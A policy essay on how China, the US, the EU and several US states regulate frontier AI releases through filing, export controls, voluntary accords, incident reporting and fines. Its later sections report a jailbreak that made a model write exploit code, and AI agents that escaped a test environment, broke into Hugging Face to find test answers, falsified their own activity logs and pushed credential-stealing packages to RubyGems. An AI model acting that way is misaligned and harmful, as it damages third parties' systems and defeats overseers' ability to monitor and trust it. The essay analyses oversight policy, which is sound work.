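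The CAC began a national campaign against AI misuse in April 2026, with unfiled models among its first targets. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reports that Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store. By September, Xiaomi's, OPPO's and Vivo's stores had also tightened their vetting of developers, and the stores were rechecking apps already on sale, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Local offices look for services that the stores miss. Beijing's office, for example, combines platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and tips.

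Global Times says authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products in the campaign's first phase. The official notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), uses a broader word meaning "dealt with", so some may have received a lesser sanction. The total also combines missing filings with weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels, with no separate figure for unfiled services. Authorities also took down nine open-source datasets and more than 1,300 listings for AI-related goods. In the second phase, which focused on harmful content, they acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps.

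An earlier campaign in Shanghai targeted unfiled products more directly. The city's cyberspace office directed 15 platforms, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products, unauthorised face and voice cloning, and advertisements and tutorials promoting them. By June 2025, platforms had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents and penalised over 1,400 accounts, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

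Regulators do penalise large companies, though not always heavily. In April 2026 they found that three ByteDance products, including the video editor Jianying, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. They summoned the operators, issued a warning, ordered corrections and had the responsible staff disciplined, but announced no fine, according to etnet's *內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026). Removal from the app stores is probably a stronger deterrent, because it immediately cuts a consumer app off from new customers.

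### What filing leaves out, and the 2026 export rules

The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing, although Anderljung and colleagues argued that a model can be dangerous before release. The tests also barely cover the dangers that frontier licensing is meant to address. The 31 risk types do not explicitly include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control.

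Filing covers some models that run on a user's own device. Three of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 run on phones. The standard requires such a service to filter its output by keyword and keep safety logs that it can upload or export. But the rules apply to services, so a person who downloads an open-weight model for private use needs no approval, and nobody filters or logs what the model produces. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could stop companies from publishing weights but evidently did not consider recent releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster adds that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars.

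In 2026 the government began to reconsider frontier releases because of concern about technology leaving the country. Officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of the largest models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, had at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranked among the world's top ten.

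The number of models covered depends heavily on which test applies. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold, but four Chinese models already exceeded the limit of two trillion parameters. Developers choose the number of parameters, so they could stay just under that limit. The top-ten test is vaguer, because it covers rankings for performance, safety or even usage, and the draft names no official ranking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

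The draft would place few restrictions on open releases. Developers would get automatic licences for open-source exports, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an app or over the internet. Until a final decision is made, exporters must register covered technology before sending it abroad. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that this duty is already in force, although its scope remains unsettled. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the registration and the procedures for open release and overseas use, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Automatic licences would be a small burden on developers today, but officials could later use the same procedure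 to refuse licences.

### Approval as leverage over speech

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, uses China to argue against a proposed US review of models before release. Because a developer earns nothing from a finished product until officials approve its release, Loesel argues, officials can demand changes that have little to do with safety. In Loesel's account, China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after launch, and became a licensing system when regulators started to withhold approval from models that did not reflect "core socialist values".

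Under the technical standard, a company that wants approval must test its model for content that is subversive or harms the national image, and filter such content out of its training data. The rules also require providers to announce that they may suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" text, and to report illegal uses to the authorities. Webster observes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights they publish, so some of this control extends abroad.

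The evidence that safety rules drift into censorship is weaker. The 2023 measures included the duty to uphold socialist values from the start, and China already had extensive controls on online speech. The Chinese system therefore shows that a government can use pre-approval to control what models output, but not that a licence confined to biological weapons, for example, would expand into censorship.

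Two features of this system would be risky in any country. First, the list of risks includes "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which lets officials widen the test without rewriting the standard. Second, the CAC announces only the services that succeed, so outsiders cannot count the refusals or learn how many were political. Requiring the regulator to publish each refusal with its reasons would make it harder to use a safety licence for other purposes.

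## The United States in 2026: export orders, informal approval and a voluntary accord

The United States has no federal law that requires a licence to release an AI model. Even so, in the summer of 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, chose who could use one of them, and held back an OpenAI model until officials were satisfied. It did this with export-control law and private requests. In the autumn it turned to a voluntary accord under which the largest developers police themselves.

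### The June order and the Commerce letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft, which Trump withdrew, allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar until March, reportedly opposed the order until officials shortened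 the period.

The order's disclaimer of licensing limits only what officials may do under the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and under a third, the order gives no one rights they can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not rely on the disclaimer to resist an order made under export law, and the Commerce Department issued such an order ten days later.

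Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter from the department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

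The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to one law firm's commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used the jailbreak to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after the company refused. He said the jailbreak gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon".

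Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that it had received only verbal evidence. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had much to gain from that result, but it named the models, several of them from other developers, so the government could easily have repeated the comparison.

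### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it, but Fable remained under the ban. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks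 quickly, and to supply computing power for government research.

Private companies did most of the technical work. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and Anthropic's engineers fixed it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both extraordinarily strong. But only the Commerce Department could keep the models off the market in the meantime.

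### OpenAI's delayed release

The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* on 26 June that the model would go first to a small group whose identities the government knew. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

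Altman and senior officials, including Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then spent weeks in what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The public launch came on 9 July, after the government told OpenAI it could proceed. The 13-day delay was much shorter than the ten months the FDA typically takes to review a drug. However, nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI had to change or what would have happened if it had refused.

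### The framework that nobody may read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies three days later. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller developers objected. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had not been at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

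In September, a coalition of policy groups asked Trump to publish the document (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), asked which models it covered and whether developers that joined could still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

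Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But that does not justify hiding the deadlines, the officials responsible or the grounds for refusal, when even China publishes its pass marks.

### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, Lutnick cited two powers in the Anthropic letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might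 reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither power had been used in this way before. When a customer abroad sends Claude a question, the model's weights stay on a server and the customer receives only the answer. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, a change that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

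The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States relied on a different rule. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology has been "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model is released when it answers questions. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the same regulations exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably does not make access to a model a deemed export.

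The letter's scope is also hard to defend. The power over military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer containing working attack code might qualify. That would justify controls on particular answers, but to justify banning the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users, which was in dispute.

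A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If the case ends because there is no longer a ban to challenge, officials will be able to send the same kind of letter to another developer.

### Licensing in practice, and the case for speed

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would alone. It points out that the administration was choosing the standards, the early users and the release dates.

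The Anthropic case fits the definition of a licence almost exactly, because the company had to apply for permission that the department could refuse or withdraw. The OpenAI case is less clear, because OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request. But it had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models within hours. In the deterrence inequality, the penalty F was the loss of worldwide sales, and p was high because a public release cannot be hidden. A developer that expected the same treatment would lose less by waiting for approval, regardless of the order's wording on licensing.

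That threat works only on public releases. Like China's filing rules, it does not reach a model that a developer uses only internally.

The argument for letting officials act first is that a dangerous jailbreak can spread in hours, while a public rule takes months to write. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a sudden and sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, in which officials stop the export and then decide who is right about the technology. Many of the government's critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

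But export law was poorly suited to this purpose. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the model, although an American criminal could have exploited the jailbreak just as easily. It shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. It also deprived defenders of Mythos, which they were using to find flaws before attackers did. The need to act quickly can excuse the lack of an explanation on the first evening, but less so after two weeks.

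On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the ban, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process it must by law follow before imposing controls on an emerging technology. A published standard would have answered most of these questions in advance.

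Companies also had no clear route of appeal. A company can take an export order to court, but a new model may lose much of its commercial value before a judge rules. An informal request is even harder to challenge, because officials need not issue a written decision or give reasons. Anthropic lost its models in an evening, whereas Alpine Securities persuaded a court to delay its expulsion from FINRA until the SEC could review it.

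### The risk of favouritism and retaliation

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February 2026 the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June letter. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

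The administration's allies denied any connection, and the GPT-5.6 request two weeks later partly supports them, since OpenAI had no such feud. But the government made a polite request to OpenAI, while it threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Sacks says this was because Anthropic had already refused to cooperate, which may be true. Without a published standard or a record of the evidence, though, nobody outside the government can tell whether it acted for security reasons or out of a grudge.

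The Center for American Progress describes several ways an administration could abuse a future decision. Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could delay one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's, perhaps a company his family had invested in. Or officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics. These cases are hypothetical, but the last resembles what Loesel describes in China, and Trump had already issued an executive order against "woke AI". The Brennan Center adds that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

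The usual proposal is to keep the emergency power but make officials account for its use. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would give federal emergency orders a basis in statute. Disclosure seems the most useful of these, because courts can review only the cases that companies bring, and a developer that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

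### The White House Accord

By September the administration was emphasising self-regulation again. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into or gained access to outside systems during tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

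Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep the model from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
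3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design has some merit, because a board committee that hears directly from an auditor is harder for managers to mislead than one that hears only from managers. But every layer of oversight is part of the company or works for it. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. In Gujarat, plants that chose and paid their own auditors got many false reports, even though those auditors, unlike the accord's, had a legal limit to measure against.

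The accord also contains no penalties. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's article in AI Central, counts 308 words, with no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores them. It also argues that the signatories gave up nothing, since they already had all four layers, and that they would benefit if Congress later turned the accord into law, because smaller competitors would have to build the same structure from scratch. The accord leaves that possibility open, saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

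The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a significant step, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, called the technology industry's past efforts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

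### Could the FTC enforce a broken promise?

A company can face legal action for breaking a voluntary promise it made in public. The FTC Act forbids businesses to deceive consumers. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the FTC still pursues AI companies for false statements, though it has cut back on cases about what their products can do. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that companies' safety statements could now be used against them. The day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over incidents in which their AI agents had got into outside systems. According to AI Central, the agency planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify.

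The accord would give the FTC only limited grounds for action. Much of its text describes what companies "should" do, although they also declare that they are "committed to doing this". A company would break a definite promise if it never hired an external auditor, but not if it hired a lenient one, because the accord sets no standard for the audit. The FTC would also have to show that the promise misled consumers, and few consumers consider a company's board committees when choosing a chatbot. A detailed claim in a company's own safety report would be easier to prove false.

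Politics could push the FTC either way. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president has been able to dismiss its commissioners, and this president wants companies to regulate themselves. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, so he may not want to protect those developers.

### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

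Another legal problem for self-regulation is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. If developers agreed to delay better models together so that none lost customers by delaying alone, that could count as such an agreement even if the motive was safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret agreement, since the executives may simply share an opinion. Still, the risk of being sued gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety staff from talking to their counterparts at other companies.

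Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish fairly safe subjects, such as how to test for a jailbreak or report a theft, from riskier agreements about release dates. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they would need this guidance soon.

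A licensing law would avoid most of the difficulty. A developer that waits because an official has refused permission has not made an agreement with its competitors, who are subject to the same rule.

### What an invited reviewer could find out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already done the kind of outside assessment that the accord's third layer calls for. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

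METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have stopped them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If a licensing authority approved a model because of its limited capability, the approval would need to expire when the next model arrived, because that safeguard disappears as models improve.

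The review also shows the value of access to confidential material. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers, journalists and investors who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view, which disclosure alone could not have corrected.

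But METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. More legal power would not entirely solve that problem, since nobody yet has a reliable test for a model's hidden aims, but a reviewer with a right of entry could at least choose its own samples and return without an invitation. METR had no power to delay a release or order better monitoring, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. As part of its investigation, the FTC also plans to compel testimony from METR, which had examined several of the agent incidents, according to AI Central. Developers may show outside reviewers even less if they expect the government to question those reviewers afterwards.

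## The EU, California, New York and Illinois: company reports backed by public fines

The White House Accord relies on companies to keep their word, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made some of the same steps compulsory. Developers still assess their own models, but they must publish the results or send them to officials, and a public authority can fine them if they don't. None of these laws requires a licence, so a developer can train and release a model without waiting for approval.

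### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market to document how the model works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings further duties for its developer.

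That developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The developer does not need a reply before it continues, so notification is a form of registration.

The developer must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft, and test it, including with simulated attacks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that concern the Commission, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

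The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to find another way to show that it complies.

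These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to correct a problem. It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

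Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. For a developer, an order to withdraw a model from the EU would have much the same effect as losing a licence, although the order would come after the model had gone on sale.

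The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself.

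### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. Each covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and reserves most duties for "large" developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it will test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and secure its unreleased models. The company chooses its own commitments, but it breaks the law if it fails to keep them.

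The table compares the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties 2028 |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
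| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

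In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement differs from licensing because the statement only identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts, and officials can't reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees it owes.

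*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the findings. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body repeats the auditor's checks, unlike in Gujarat, where an independent agency did. The audit also focuses on whether the developer complied with the Act and its own framework, so a company could receive a good report by following a weak framework.

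All three laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they fine only large developers for failing to do so. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little could therefore train a model above the compute threshold, conceal an accident and owe no fine under these laws.

Earlier versions of the California and New York bills were stricter. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and limited several types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts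 New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Incidents reported and unreported

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, looking for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents were involved and 700 took part in the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute. Some agents falsified the records of their own activity.

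OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public and to the AI Office. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

All three incidents began before the Commission could fine anyone. The RubyGems case may therefore be weak evidence of how companies will behave now that they face penalties. OpenAI may also have believed that it had no duty to report, because the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is unclear.

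The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, before they added rules for general-purpose models. The attack on Hugging Face could plausibly count only as harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice requires its signatories to report them. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and companies can decline to sign the code.

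It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that are not on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI launched it publicly while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it.

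California's SB 53 would miss many incidents of this kind. A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if the event causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but that term covers only more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident only if its behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks developers cannot judge with confidence. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their shorter deadline mainly speeds up reports of very rare events.

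An incident report to California can be very brief, giving only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the report but has no power under SB 53 to demand a follow-up. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

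California was also slow to start. In February 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and offered contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymous combined figures, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported to the state.

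The clearest enforcement activity so far has come from the EU. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Euronews described this as the first test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Soares reports that before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them early, arguing that the system would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. But fining American companies can provoke the US government. After the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences.

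### What a $1 million fine can deter

The deterrence inequality compares the expected fine with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has promised in its framework to spend a month testing whether each new model could help with biological weapons. It skips the tests for one model and releases it a month early. If the early release adds 3% to that month's revenue, and the extra sales cost almost nothing to supply, the developer gains about $50 million.

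New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. To deter this developer, the probability of punishment would have to exceed

$50 million ÷ $1 million = 50, or 5,000%

which is impossible. Even if New York caught and fined every offender, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $49 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Probability of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 5,000% |
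| New York, later violation | $3 million | 1,667% |
| New York's original bill, first violation | $10 million | 500% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 8.3% |

The EU's maximum fine would deter the developer if the Commission punished more than one offender in 12. But the Commission may impose much less. If it usually fined companies $60 million, it would have to punish more than five offenders in six. A fixed maximum also matters less as a company grows. New York's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large, but 0.005% for the one in this example.

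New York's attorney general could accuse a company of several violations at once, such as failing to follow its framework, making a misleading statement and not reporting an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws do not clearly limit penalties to one violation a day. Even so, the attorney general would have to prove 18 violations and win the maximum fine for each before the total exceeded $50 million.

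A company may also fear bad publicity or the loss of customers, which could cost it more than the fine. The state fines alone can deter violations that save a company little, such as publishing a document late, but they are far too small to make a large developer postpone a valuable release.

### Information from employees, customers and victims

How likely a company is to be punished depends partly on what officials learn from people outside its management. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or a responsible manager. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

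Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who reports a concern monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois has similar rules on retaliation and internal reporting.

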